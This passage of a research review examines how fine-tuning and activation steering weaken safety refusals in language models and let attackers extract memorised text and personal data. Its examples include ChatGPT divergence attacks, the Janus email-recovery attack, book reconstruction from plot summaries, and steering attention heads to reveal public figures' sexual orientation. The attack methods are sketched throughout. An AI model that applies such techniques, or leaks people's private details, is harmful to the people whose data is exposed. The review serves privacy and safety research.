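Pandey, Simko and colleagues, in *Accidental Vulnerability*, found a much smaller effect in the same Llama model. They also used LoRA, then attacked the model with three automated searches for adversarial prompts. Average attack success rose from 18.8 percent to 20.4 percent after training on Alpaca, 20.0 percent on electrical engineering data and 21.7 percent on either legal or cybersecurity data. Two openly harmful datasets raised it to 42.5 and 61.7 percent. The rates for each attack differ by multiples of about 1.25 points, which suggests 80 test prompts per attack, so many of the smaller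 rises amount to one or two extra answers.

The difference between the two studies probably comes largely from how they trained and tested the model. Pandey and colleagues used a quarter of the other study's learning rate and stopped training once the loss fell to a set level. Their adversarial prompts also succeeded fairly often before fine-tuning, so their baseline was much higher.

The study's main aim was to find out which features of a dataset predict vulnerability. Attack success was higher for datasets with longer or more toxic responses, and lower for those with more positive prompts or more varied vocabulary in their responses. The correlation between attack success and response length was 0.71. However, the study used only six datasets, two of them openly harmful, and the reported p-values are consistent with 18 data points. If each dataset's features were counted more than once,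 those p-values are too small. With six independent points, a correlation of 0.71 would not be statistically significant. The results suggest some features worth checking, but a company could not use them to predict how safe its own dataset is.

How much fine-tuning weakens refusals may depend on the original safety training as well as the new data. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, gave copies of Llama-2-7B different safety training and then fine-tuned them on the same harmless data. The safety examples resembled the later data for some copies and differed from it for others, as measured by the model's internal activity. The researchers expected guardrails to be weaker when the two datasets were similar.

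With 5,000 safety examples, 44.7 percent of responses to harmful requests were unsafe after training on Alpaca if the safety examples resembled Alpaca's data, and 39.7 percent if they didn't. The pattern was less clear with 1,000 examples, where a random selection did worse than either similar or dissimilar examples (56.3 percent, against 48.3 and 45.3). Using all 7,774 available safety examples lowered the rate to 32.3 percent.

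The largest gap in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* was 10.3 percentage points. It appeared, for example, in a larger Llama model fine-tuned on SAMSum, where the rates were 80.3 and 70.0 percent. But the copies with similar safety data were already about 6 points worse on average before that fine-tuning, so much of this gap may be unrelated to how well the guardrails survived.

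Differences between models can also be misleading. In 2024, Qi and colleagues found that training on SAMSum raised attack success from 1.5 to 23.4 percent in Llama-2 but only from 1.8 to 2.0 percent in Google's Gemma. However, they trained Gemma at a quarter of Llama-2's learning rate, so the smaller increase may not mean that Gemma's refusals are harder to weaken.

The 138 fine-tunes appeared in a November 2026 paper, but the models date from 2024 and 2025 and have at most 32 billion weights. The size of the effect could be quite different in the much larger models companies released in 2026.

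### Small changes in the test change the result

Repeating a fine-tuning run with a different random seed, which determines details such as the order of the training examples, can change how much the run weakens refusals. In the LoRA runs in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, changing only the seed altered harmful compliance by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. For 4 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, the seed determined whether the rise in harmful compliance passed the paper's 10-point threshold for weakened refusals.

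Fraser and colleagues studied this instability by testing 150 saved versions of two small open-weight models on 440 unsafe requests. They repeated each fine-tuning run with five seeds. After four passes over Dolly, one Llama model answered 73 to 82 percent of the requests, depending on the seed and on randomness in generating the answers. Repeated tests of a single saved model also gave different scores, which usually varied more after fine-tuning than before. In one case, the same model refused to write a racist insult in one attempt and wrote it in another.

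Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are. Raising it from 0 to 0.7 made the fine-tuned Llama models more harmful on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral models. A company that tests its chatbot at temperature 0 and deploys it at 0.7 could underestimate how harmful it is.

The measured effect of fine-tuning also depends on the benchmark. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) examines guard models, language models used as external filters. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised overall attack success from 9.2 to 17.1 percent, with a rise of 13.0 points on one set of harmful requests but only 3.2 on another. An external filter can therefore become less reliable if a company fine-tunes it.

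Fraser and colleagues got the opposite result with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which became less harmful after they fine-tuned it through OpenAI's service. They suspect that OpenAI added safety measures during training or use, and the training log included a reference to a safety evaluation. The result is encouraging for customers of such services, but it doesn't show whether fine-tuning weakened the model's own refusals.

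Most of these differences are small compared with the jump from near 0 to 80 percent that openly harmful data can cause, but they are large enough to hide or exaggerate rises of a few points, such as those in *Accidental Vulnerability*. Studies that report one run per dataset can show large effects but are a poor basis for ranking datasets or models.

### Requests for private data

These tests mostly count how often a model answers harmful requests, so they don't measure how much private data it leaks. Instructions for robbing a bank can come from general knowledge, but a customer's address has to come from a particular record. A model with a higher attack success rate may also disclose more of the records it can reproduce, but the rate doesn't measure how many it can reproduce.

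The scores can also include harmless answers. When Fraser and colleagues asked for insults to use at a family dinner, one fine-tuned model replied with a harmless remark about the economy, and the automated judge still counted the request as fulfilled.

Even disclosure may not rise in proportion to the general score. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning consistently weakened refusals more for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other kinds. A model that became 20 points more compliant on average could have changed much more or much less on requests for personal data. Privacy can also get worse while refusals hold steady, as it did for DeepSeek-V3.1 in the Enron test.

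## Recovering text from the original training data

Every model that a company fine-tunes still contains the text its original developer trained into the weights. A chatbot normally outputs very little of this text, but researchers have extracted more, sometimes by prompting alone and sometimes by training the model further. Most of their experiments count passages of books, web pages or code, because researchers can check those against public copies. They report how much text they extracted but seldom how often the model refused, so working out what each result implies about guardrails takes some care.

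### A chatbot that seemed to have memorised little

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind ChatGPT, with open models that had no safety training. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) revised that work and added a fine-tuning attack. In the basic test, the researchers prompted each model with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia, then searched its output for passages of at least 50 tokens that also appeared in nine terabytes of public web text. They used this text in place of OpenAI's secret training data, so the test misses anything the model memorised from other sources.

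By this measure, between 0.09 and 1.4 percent of the open models' output was memorised text, compared with 0.02 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Either GPT-3.5 Turbo had memorised much less, or its chat training was keeping the text out of its answers. Results from GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which follows instructions but doesn't act as a chatbot, support the second explanation. The researchers assume that the two models are about the same size, but 0.85 percent of Instruct's output was memorised text, about 40 times the share for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

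The researchers then pushed the chatbot out of its usual style by giving it a repetitive task. It performed the task correctly several hundred times before drifting into unrelated text. Much of that text was nonsense, but some matched the web collection word for word. During this attack the model produced training text about 150 times as often as it had with the Wikipedia snippets, and three times as often as the Instruct model did. For $200 the researchers obtained 27,171 distinct memorised passages. The longest, a website's terms of service, was more than 4,000 characters long.

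OpenAI has since patched this attack, which never worked well on other models. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro stopped doing the task in 44 percent of 3,750 attempts, but the researchers found passages from only 23 training documents in its output. The largest LLaMA model also strayed from the task often, but it produced memorised text in less than 0.14 percent of cases.

The 150-fold rise shows that chat behaviour as a whole had kept memorised text out of the model's replies, but not how much of that effect, if any, came from refusals. A model wouldn't normally refuse a snippet of Wikipedia. A chatbot treats the snippet as a message to answer, whereas a plain language model would continue the article. The chat interface also makes memorised text harder to extract. The companion post *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* explains that users have no direct access to the underlying language model,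 and that the chat software puts every message into a fixed format before the model receives it.

### Training ChatGPT to complete text again

If chat behaviour hides training text, an attacker can try to remove that behaviour by fine-tuning. Nasr and colleagues did this through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, using 1,000 examples that taught the model to continue a document from its first few words. They took one set of examples from random documents in the Pile, a public pretraining dataset, and another from passages that the repetitive-task attack had already extracted. The experiments cost $3 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and $30 for GPT-4. The researchers also repeated them on Meta's open-weight Llama-2-Chat.

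They then repeated the Wikipedia test with 1,000 snippets, looking for memorised passages that were not in the fine-tuning examples. The table gives the share of each model's output that was memorised text.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After training on random documents | After training on extracted passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.08% | 4.27% | 16.87% |
| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 4.80% | 11.35% |
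| Llama-2-Chat (70B) | 0% | 0.12% | 1.44% |

In the most successful case, almost a quarter of GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses contained at least one memorised passage, up from 0.3 percent. The paper describes this rise as 210-fold in one place and more than 900-fold in another, apparently because the second comparison starts from the lower rate in the first experiment. *Extracting (Even More) Training Data From Production Language Models*, a blog post that Rando and Tramèr published with SPY Lab in July 2024, instead reports extracting five times as many training documents as the repetitive-task attack. The percentages are more reliable than these multiples.

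The fine-tuned models could also reproduce text from a chosen document. The researchers supplied its opening and checked whether the model's next 50 tokens matched the original. They matched for more than 75 percent of passages the researchers already knew GPT-3.5 Turbo had memorised, and for about 4 percent of excerpts from published books, which may or may not have been in the training data. The book prompts averaged 315 tokens, so an attacker would already need a good part of the text. A fine-tuned GPT-4 also reproduced portions of several *New York Times* articles.

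The Llama figures suggest that fine-tuning doesn't fully restore the model that existed before chat training. The pretrained Llama-2 produced 4.11 percent memorised text in the same test, almost three times as much as the best fine-tuned chat version. Chat training may have erased some of the text, or fine-tuning may have left some of the chat behaviour in place.

The choice of fine-tuning examples also mattered. In the two OpenAI models, already extracted passages worked roughly two to four times as well as random documents, although both sets taught the same task. The extracted passages probably steered the models towards the kind of text the models had memorised best, an effect separate from the loss of chat behaviour.

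### Confusing an open-weight model

Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, looked for a signal that appears just before a model emits memorised text. When they tried the repetitive-task attack on Llama 2, a run of unusually uncertain predictions came first. They measured the uncertainty as entropy:

H_t = −Σ p_t(u) log p_t(u)

where p_t(u) is the probability that the model gives to token u at position t, and the sum runs over every token in its vocabulary. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and high when many tokens are about equally likely. The researchers used the model's weights to search for inputs that keep entropy high, then entered them as raw text without the usual chat format.

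Aligned models resisted this attack, so the researchers first fine-tuned them on questions paired with wrong answers, which was meant to weaken the chat behaviour and confuse the model. The share of Llama-2-Chat's responses that contained a memorised passage rose from 1.2 percent before the fine-tuning to 3.0 percent after it, or from 6 to 15 of the 500 responses in each test. The share with at least a near match, meaning a passage with up to five wrong tokens, rose from 1.8 to 5.4 percent. Strings of random tokens worked almost as well on the fine-tuned model as the carefully chosen inputs (2.4 percent exact matches and 5.4 percent near matches), so most of the gain seems to have come from the fine-tuning.

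Fine-tuning on harmless data, the condition closest to what an ordinary company does, lowered exact matches to 0.7 percent but raised near matches to 3.6 percent. These results don't clearly show that ordinary fine-tuning makes the attack more effective.

The full attack recovered more from a newer model, Llama-3-Instruct with 70 billion weights, at rates of 6.0 percent for exact matches and 17.2 percent for near matches. The earlier fine-tuning attack on ChatGPT, adapted to the same model, had rates of 1.0 and 1.8 percent. But chat models still leaked much less than a model without chat training. The same kind of input drew exact matches from pretrained Llama 2 in 22.2 percent of responses, about seven times the rate for the fine-tuned chat version.

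### Books from plot summaries

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained models to expand plot summaries into prose. A company might want this for a writing assistant, whereas it has no reason to train its chatbot on wrong answers. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. All three models refuse to reproduce long passages of such books when a user asks directly.

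The researchers cut each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarise each one at about half its length. In fine-tuning, the models learned to produce an original excerpt from its summary, the author's name and a word count. The researchers then gave the models summaries from books that were not in the fine-tuning data and collected 100 responses for each, so any long passage the models reproduced had to come from earlier training. For 30 of the 81 test books, the models had been fine-tuned on other works by the same author, while for the other 51, none of them by Haruki Murakami, they had been fine-tuned only on Murakami's books.

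The main measure is called book memorisation coverage:

coverage = (words of the book that fall inside at least one match) ÷ (all words in the book)

A match is a run of five or more words that appears both in a response and anywhere in the book. The researchers removed runs of five or more words that were also in the prompt, then pooled the matches from all responses for all excerpts.

Aligned GPT-4o averaged 7.36 percent coverage and never produced more than 26 consecutive words of a book. After fine-tuning, coverage across the three models averaged 35.2 percent when they were trained on the same author and 48.5 percent when they were trained on Murakami. Coverage varied widely by book, reaching 85 to 90 percent for a few. GPT-4o's coverage of Kazuo Ishiguro's *Never Let Me Go* rose from 8.4 to 60.8 percent, and its longest unbroken match rose from 12 words to 225. For Ian McEwan's *On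 Chesil Beach*, coverage reached only 19.6 percent and the longest match was 33 words. The longest match in the study exceeded 460 words.

The two groups contained different books, so the higher average after training on Murakami doesn't show that an unrelated author is better training material. The Murakami group included bestsellers such as *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*, and coverage rose with a book's number of ratings on Goodreads (a rank correlation of 0.70), presumably because popular books appear more often in training data.

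Liu and colleagues studied how chat training affects memorised text using Llama-3.1-405B, which is available with and without it. The pretrained version reached 92.0 percent coverage, with an unbroken passage of up to 2,680 words. In the chat version, coverage was between 10.5 and 24.5 percent, depending on the book. Fine-tuning the chat version on Murakami's books raised coverage to between 49.7 and 80.3 percent. It also raised coverage of two French novels, although the fine-tuning text was all in English. Chat training had left much of the text in the weights, and fine-tuning on a fairly ordinary task was enough to make the model produce it again.

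This is some of the best evidence that alignment suppresses memorised text, though not mainly through refusals. Given a summary of a scene, aligned GPT-4o complied by writing a new version in its own words, while the fine-tuned model wrote the scene as it appeared in the book. A company could therefore restore every refusal in the fine-tuned model and still find that it recites novels, as long as the requests look like ordinary writing tasks.

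The researchers also varied the fine-tuning text, using Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* as the test book. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, had about the same effect as training on Murakami's, while machine-written stories had a much weaker effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that extraction depends on training with text the model had probably seen before, which restores access to what it stored. If fine-tuning worked only by weakening guardrails, the machine-written stories should have worked about as well, since they taught the same task. That argument assumes both kinds of training weakened guardrails equally, which the comparison did not measure.

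### Cooper's objections

Cooper, who also co-authored the ChatGPT experiments, argues that the coverage figures do not validly measure memorisation. They count five-word matches, far shorter than the usual minimum of 50 tokens (about 37 words). Many of these matches could occur by chance, because the researchers generate 100 responses per excerpt and so compare each book with about 100 times its own length of text. If a matching phrase occurs six times in the book, all six places count as covered. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20 and 51 percent even though no response contained more than 20 consecutive words of its target excerpt.

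The summaries are another problem because they name the characters, follow the original order of events and sometimes repeat the book's wording. Removing shared five-word stretches doesn't remove the individual words, which a capable model can put back together. Cooper imagines a book with a sentence about Frodo and Sam going down to a marsh. If the summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and the marsh, the model could produce the exact sentence without having memorised it. The code for GPT-4o made this more likely because it included an instruction to use every sentence of the summary in order.

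Running the whole procedure on books published after the models' training would have been a good control, because any coverage of those books would have to come from coincidence or from the summaries. The version of the paper that Cooper reviewed had no such test. Its comparison with machine-written stories changed the fine-tuning text but kept the same test book, so it couldn't show how much of the measured coverage was false. Fine-tuning on real novels may also have taught the models to write more like published fiction, which would produce more accidental matches.

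Training on the machine-written stories also raised GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* from 6.3 to 19.4 percent, although its longest match stayed at 18 words. After the same training, Gemini produced a match of 64 words and DeepSeek one of 90.

Cooper also criticises the paper for leaving out the cost, and estimates it at $11,500 to $14,400 for GPT-4o alone, or roughly $140 to $180 a book. Nearly all of that is for generating the responses, since the fine-tuning would have cost about $300. The attacker gets only scattered fragments, and needs a copy of the book both to write the summaries and to put the fragments in order. This is a strong objection to the claim that people would use the method instead of buying books. It matters less for privacy, where one short passage about a person can do harm.

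The long passages are less disputed. Cooper accepts them as genuine extraction, says no model could reassemble a 200-word passage from a summary, and thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal huge amounts of undiscovered memorised text. The dispute is about how much of each book the models had memorised, and whether 85 or 90 percent is a meaningful answer.

### What the revised paper adds

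In a later version of the paper, Liu and colleagues break coverage down by match length, which directly answers one of the complaints. Each word counts towards the longest match that contains it.

| Length of match | Share of covered words, trained on Murakami | Share of covered words, trained on same author |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| 20–49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
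| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |

Most of the coverage therefore comes from matches too short to count as memorised under the usual 37-word standard. Multiplying the shares by average coverage gives a rough estimate for the Murakami experiments: about 3 percent of the average book falls in matches of at least 50 words, and about 6 percent in matches of at least 20. The figure for the 37-word standard would be between the two. For models trained on the same author, the equivalent range is roughly 0.6 to 1.2 percent.

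Some books were far above those averages. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9 percent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in matches of at least 50 words, and 43.6 percent each of *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. Near-complete memorisation of a book is therefore possible, but it seems to be limited to a few very popular titles.

The revision also estimates how much coverage arises by chance. Comparing 30 of the books with unrelated books gave average coverage of 0.9 percent, and comparing them with the fine-tuned models' responses about unrelated books gave 11.1 percent. Both figures are well below the main results, so common phrases alone can't explain the rise after fine-tuning.

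The second figure is higher than aligned GPT-4o's average of 7.36 percent, so all of the aligned model's coverage could be coincidence. The fine-tuned models also seem to write in a way that produces more accidental matches with any novel, as Cooper suspected. The increases in coverage that the paper reports, by factors of 2.5 to more than 15, reflect both this change in style and real recall.

This control doesn't test the summaries either, because each response about an unrelated book started from that book's summary, which had no clues to the wording of the book under test. Liu and colleagues checked separately whether excerpts with more revealing summaries led to longer matches. Across 73,170 pairs of excerpt and model, the correlations were all between −0.09 and 0.09. That is good evidence that clues in the summaries don't explain the long passages, which Cooper had already accepted.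 It reveals little about the short matches that make up most of the coverage. A test on newly published books would be more convincing because it would catch both kinds of error at once. According to a footnote, which doesn't give the cost, testing more than 80 books was too expensive to repeat for the other aligned models.

The long passages show that fine-tuning can make a model output pretraining text that an aligned model doesn't. The coverage figures are too uncertain to say how much more of this text becomes available.

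### Why fine-tuning can also reduce extraction

Fine-tuning has had the opposite effect in code models. Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, tested StarCoder2-15B, an open model for writing code. They retrieved 54.9 percent of the extractable pretraining data in their benchmark before fine-tuning and 23.5 percent after.

The choice of starting model probably explains much of the difference. StarCoder2-15B is a pretrained model with no chat persona or safety training to stop it from continuing memorised code when given the opening. Fine-tuning can therefore reveal little that was hidden, but it can still overwrite some of what the model stored. Schwarzschild and colleagues saw a similar loss with the codes they planted, which were harder to recover if they had appeared early in training.

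A hypothetical example shows how the same fine-tuning could make a chat model reproduce more of its original training data but make a pretrained model reproduce less. Suppose a pretrained model has stored 500 passages from that data and produces all of them when prompted. Chat training leaves them in the weights but cuts the share produced to 2 percent, so the chat model produces only 10. Fine-tuning then erases 200 of the stored passages and raises the share produced to half, so the chat model now produces 150 of the remaining 300. The same fine-tuning would reduce the original pretrained model's output from 500 passages to 300.

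The Llama experiments fit this pattern. Fine-tuned chat versions produced more memorised text than the chat models they started from, but less than the pretrained versions. Some of the chat behaviour may have survived fine-tuning, so producing less than the pretrained versions doesn't prove that any memorised text was erased.

The fine-tuning data can also affect how much pretraining text can be extracted. Fine-tuning on text that resembles the pretraining data seems to make memorized text easier to extract, as Woolf's novels did, while a narrow or unfamiliar task may do little except overwrite it. A company can't assume that its own fine-tuning will make extraction easier or harder, but if it starts from a chat model, there is more hidden text to expose.

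### How far books and code stand in for private text

Public books and code are convenient for testing because researchers can tell when a model has reproduced them, but they are also much easier to memorise than most private text. A famous novel exists in many copies, and a common piece of code recurs in thousands of projects, while a customer complaint posted on a forum may appear only once. The link between a book's popularity and its coverage suggests that extraction rates for such rare text would be far lower. Personal details that many pages repeat, such as a public figure's date of birth or the contact details in a company's website footer, are more like the books.

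The attacks also differ in what the attacker must already know. The plot summaries came from the books themselves, and the targeted attack on ChatGPT needed a long opening passage, which someone looking for a stranger's address seldom has. Attacks that start from random snippets don't require that knowledge, but the attacker can't choose whose details come out. They may also miss private text because, as Ko and colleagues point out, prompts taken from Wikipedia favour public material.

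In the ChatGPT experiments, Nasr and colleagues counted personal details directly but roughly, using automatic pattern matching that makes mistakes and can't distinguish a private phone number from a company's switchboard. In the repetitive-task attack, 1,455 of 15,309 responses (9.5 percent) contained a phone number or email address. The fine-tuning attack produced far more memorised text but only six such details, four from GPT-3.5 Turbo (in three responses) and two from GPT-4. All six came from models trained on already extracted passages. Even with the rough counts, a large increase in memorised text clearly doesn't have to bring a similar increase in personal data.

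The tests can also underestimate private leakage. They count a passage only if it appears in the researchers' collection of public text, so they would miss a document reproduced from a licensed or private source. The 50-token minimum also excludes short details such as phone numbers. Fine-tuning also increased recall in Zhang and Mireshghallah's Enron test, which had neither limitation.

Liu and colleagues found that extraction rose sharply when models were fine-tuned on published novels and much less when they were fine-tuned on stories that had never been on the web. The retailer's support tickets have mostly not been on the web either, so if the researchers' explanation is right, fine-tuning on them should bring out less pretraining text than fine-tuning on novels. Nobody in these experiments tested this. A publisher or news company that fine-tunes a chat model on its archive would have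 more reason to worry, because much of that archive may already be in the model.

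## Recovering forgotten or deleted personal details

A model can learn which email address belongs to a particular person and later stop producing that address. Training on other subjects may have displaced the association, safety training may have taught the model to refuse requests for it, or the developer may have tried to delete it. In each case, some of the association can remain in the weights, and further training can bring it back.

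### How a forgotten link survives

Neural networks often get worse at old tasks as they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Despite the name, a network may still have the old information. It computes its answer in a series of layers, so changing the last few can produce wrong answers even if the earlier layers still hold the right information.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *The Janus Interface*, looked for this effect in the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They trained it on names and email addresses from the Enron archive, then on Wikipedia articles to make it forget them, and finally on a small sample of the original pairs. After each of the last two stages, they compared the model's internal activity with what it had been just after learning the addresses. The Wikipedia training left most layers largely unchanged and mainly altered the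 last one. Training on 0.1 percent of the pairs then brought the activity close to its original pattern, even for people who weren't in the sample.

The likely reason is similar to why some harmless examples weaken refusals. Training on a person's name and address would restore the model's link between the two, but the attacker doesn't have that address. Training on other people's addresses can work instead, because it changes the weights in a similar direction.

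### Email addresses from GPT-2

The Janus attack exploits this. An attacker who has a few real pairs from the original training data fine-tunes the model on them, then asks about other people in the same format. The researchers first taught GPT-2 several sets of personal details, then made it forget them by training it on Wikipedia text. The table shows how many details the largest version, GPT-2 XL, produced before and after fine-tuning on 30 pairs.

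| Detail requested | Number tested | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses, whole Enron set | 10,097 | 0.11% | 35.19% |
| Email addresses outside enron.com | 3,283 | 0.19% | 3.71% |
| Places linked to people in court judgments | 4,518 | 0.22% | 6.16% |
| Social security numbers | 1,618 | 0.06% | 2.08% |

In a second version of the attack, the attacker has no names and uses random strings instead. Across 10,000 queries, the share of the Enron names that GPT-2 XL produced rose from 0.08 to 1.22 percent. The paper reports that both attacks increased the number of recovered details more than tenfold. GPT-2 had no safety training, so none of this increase came from weaker refusals.

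Much of the 35 percent probably came from guessing, because most Enron addresses follow a pattern based on the person's name. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and their other experiments suggest guessing has a large effect. In the slightly smaller GPT-2 Large, putting five example pairs in the prompt, with no further training, raised recovery from 0.07 to 18.11 percent. Fine-tuning on a single pair raised it to 15.47 percent. The model also copied the domains in its examples. When all the fine-tuning examples were Yahoo addresses, nearly 90 percent of its answers were too.

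A useful control would have been a GPT-2 that had never trained on the Enron emails, fine-tuned on the same 30 pairs. The researchers compared real pairs with pairs the model had never seen, but they reported only how each set affected the model's internal activity, not how many addresses the model recovered with each.

There are far fewer social security numbers, but they are better evidence of memory because nine-digit numbers are very hard to guess. The percentages correspond to a rise from 1 recovered number to about 34. The format of the fine-tuning data also mattered. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on raw excerpts and then gave it the 100 tokens before each number, it produced none, whereas fine-tuning on pairs recovered 1.89 percent.

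These models had learned the details recently and then trained on a fairly small collection of Wikipedia text. A commercial model goes through far more training after learning a link early in pretraining, so it may retain less of that link.

### The same attack on aligned models

Chen and colleagues also attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They asked for Enron addresses and compared fine-tuning with jailbreak prompts, meant to get past refusals.

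| Method | Responses containing an address | Correct among those addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompt | 83.4% | 0% |
| Jailbreak prompt with five example pairs | 99.2% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 pairs | 100% | 69.9% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 pairs | 100% | 65.8% |

The jailbreak prompts stopped the model from refusing, but every address it gave was wrong. To recover the addresses, fine-tuning must therefore have done more than stop refusals.

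Fine-tuning may have taught the model Enron's address format as well as reviving particular links between names and addresses. The researchers didn't report a separate result for addresses outside enron.com, so the 69.9 percent has the same weakness as the 35 percent for GPT-2. Most of the wrong addresses after the jailbreaks didn't have Enron's domain. Oddly, the five examples in the prompt didn't correct this, though similar examples helped GPT-2 a great deal. The jailbreak text around them may have encouraged the model to make things up.

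Llama-2-7B produced no correct Enron addresses with any method, even though it answered nearly every request. Chen and colleagues suggest that Meta had excluded the archive from its pretraining data. If so, the model had no memorized addresses for fine-tuning to expose. When they asked where people mentioned in Wikipedia lived, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers from below 1 percent to 4.8 percent in Llama-2 and 14.9 percent in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But a place of residence is much easier to guess than an email address.

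In December 2023, *The New York Times* reported that researchers had used fine-tuning to get email addresses of its staff from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Work addresses at a single employer are often predictable, so the case is weak evidence that the model had memorised them.

The same month, *We Found Exploits in GPT-4's Fine-tuning & Assistants APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2023) described a similar test by the research organisation FAR AI. The team fine-tuned GPT-4 on 10 questions and correct answers about people's email addresses, then asked it for the addresses of 20 other AI researchers. It got at least 10 right, including some that would be hard to guess from the name. AI researchers often print their addresses on their papers, so the addresses may have appeared many times in the model's training data. The team also found that fine-tuning on 15 harmful or 100 harmless examples could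 remove GPT-4's core safeguards, so training on the address pairs may have both weakened its refusals and improved its recall.

Zhang and Mireshghallah's Enron test is firmer evidence that fine-tuning improves recall in aligned models, because it excluded addresses that followed an obvious pattern.

### Overriding refusals without retraining

Nakka and colleagues changed how models responded to intrusive questions without altering their weights. They asked three aligned open-weight models for the sexual orientation of public figures, a sensitive detail that researchers can sometimes check against public statements. For each attention head, a component that passes information between different positions in the text, they trained a simple classifier to predict whether the model would refuse or disclose. They then shifted the activity of the most predictive heads while the model was answering:

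a′ = a + αw

where a is the head's normal activity, w is the direction the classifier learned and α sets the size of the shift. Negative values of α pushed the model towards disclosure. This technique, called activation steering, can't add facts to a model. A correct answer must come from something the model had already stored or from a guess.

The researchers tested only people whose orientation the model hadn't disclosed when asked plainly.

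| Model | People tested | Disclosed after steering | Disclosures judged factual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 769 | 628 (81.6%) | 505 (80.4%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 301 | 289 (96.0%) | 260 (89.9%) |
| GLM-4-9B | 264 | 212 (80.3%) | 146 (68.8%) |

Factual answers covered 55 to 86 percent of the people tested. This is a generous estimate, because the researchers tried 66 combinations of settings on each person and counted a success if any one worked. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether the answers were true and could count any personal fact in the response. The researchers checked answers by hand only until they had confirmed 10 for each model. Sexual orientation also has few common values, so a model can often guess correctly, and the study had no invented people as controls. In some cases, the model had not originally refused to answer, but had said it lacked the information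 or had answered vaguely.

Even so, some of the hand-checked answers correctly named partners, which are much harder to guess. Overriding a model's refusals can evidently expose some real information it has stored.

The contrast with GPT-3.5 Turbo, where jailbreaks produced no correct addresses, probably comes from the kind of fact requested. Many web pages may discuss a celebrity's relationships, while an office worker's address may appear in only one archive. Weaker refusals alone are likely to expose widely published details much more often than rare ones.

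When asked directly, without any steering, seven open-weight models disclosed the information for between 1.5 and 84 percent of the public figures, depending on the model. For well-known people, a company's choice of starting model could therefore matter as much as any damage from fine-tuning.

### Fine-tuning on mathematics and code

Companies usually fine-tune models for tasks unrelated to recovering email addresses. Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) tested this more ordinary case with Llama-2 in *Decomposed Trust*. They fine-tuned the base version, which has no chat or safety training, and the aligned chat version on either mathematics or programming. They then gave each model the text that came before an email address in the Enron archive.

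The leakage rate is the average of three rates: how often the model produced the exact email address, the correct username and the correct domain. The table gives the results with 200 tokens of preceding text.

| Starting model | Refusals: original → maths / code | Leakage: original → maths / code |
|---|---|---|
| Base, 7B weights | 0.1% → 0.1% / 0.1% | 2.12% → 1.50% / 3.01% |
| Chat, 7B weights | 77.1% → 33.6% / 59.4% | 0.00% → 0.38% / 0.02% |
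| Base, 13B weights | 0.2% → 0.1% / 0.3% | 1.91% → 3.99% / 1.93% |
| Chat, 13B weights | 58.1% → 36.0% / 46.1% | 0.02% → 0.71% / 0.08% |

The chat models leaked far less than the base models. Asante and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had no consistent effect on leakage, which is true of all the models taken together, but among the chat models, refusals fell and leakage rose in all four comparisons. The chat models still leaked very little. After training on mathematics, they produced 0.05 and 0.30 percent of the exact addresses, and after training on code they produced none.

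Weaker refusals don't seem to explain most of the increase. After training on mathematics, the smaller chat model answered 2.9 times as many requests, but its leakage rose more than 70-fold, from almost nothing. The larger model answered 1.5 times as many, and its leakage rose roughly 35-fold. Perhaps fine-tuning made the models more likely to continue the email they were given instead of replying to it, as it did in the experiments with books and web pages.

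The models may not have memorised the addresses. If Meta excluded the Enron archive from the pretraining data, as Chen and colleagues suspected, the models must have inferred the addresses from names and domains in the preceding text. A test with emails from outside the pretraining data would show how often they could do that.

Asante and colleagues also tested contextual disclosure by asking for personal details that had appeared earlier in the conversation. They put example exchanges before the request. The chat models disclosed less than the base models when the examples showed refusals, but when the examples showed successful disclosures, the chat models tended to follow them and disclose the details. Fine-tuning had mixed effects on the chat models in both cases.

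The paper is mainly about compression, which shrinks a model by replacing its weight matrices with smaller approximations. Compressing a 13-billion-weight Llama-2 that had no chat training made it leak less Enron data. But its leakage of details from the conversation rose from 5.7 percent to between 26 and 57 percent when the prompt contained no examples. The researchers attribute this rise to damaged refusals, but the model had refused only 2.4 percent of these requests before compression, so lost refusals could account for only a small part of the rise.

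### Details that surface after later training

Personal details can also resurface without anyone choosing training data to recover them. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted Enron email addresses into Wikipedia text, using each address once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on that text. They saved a copy of the model after each tenth of the training and prompted each copy with 25,000 short excerpts from random web pages.

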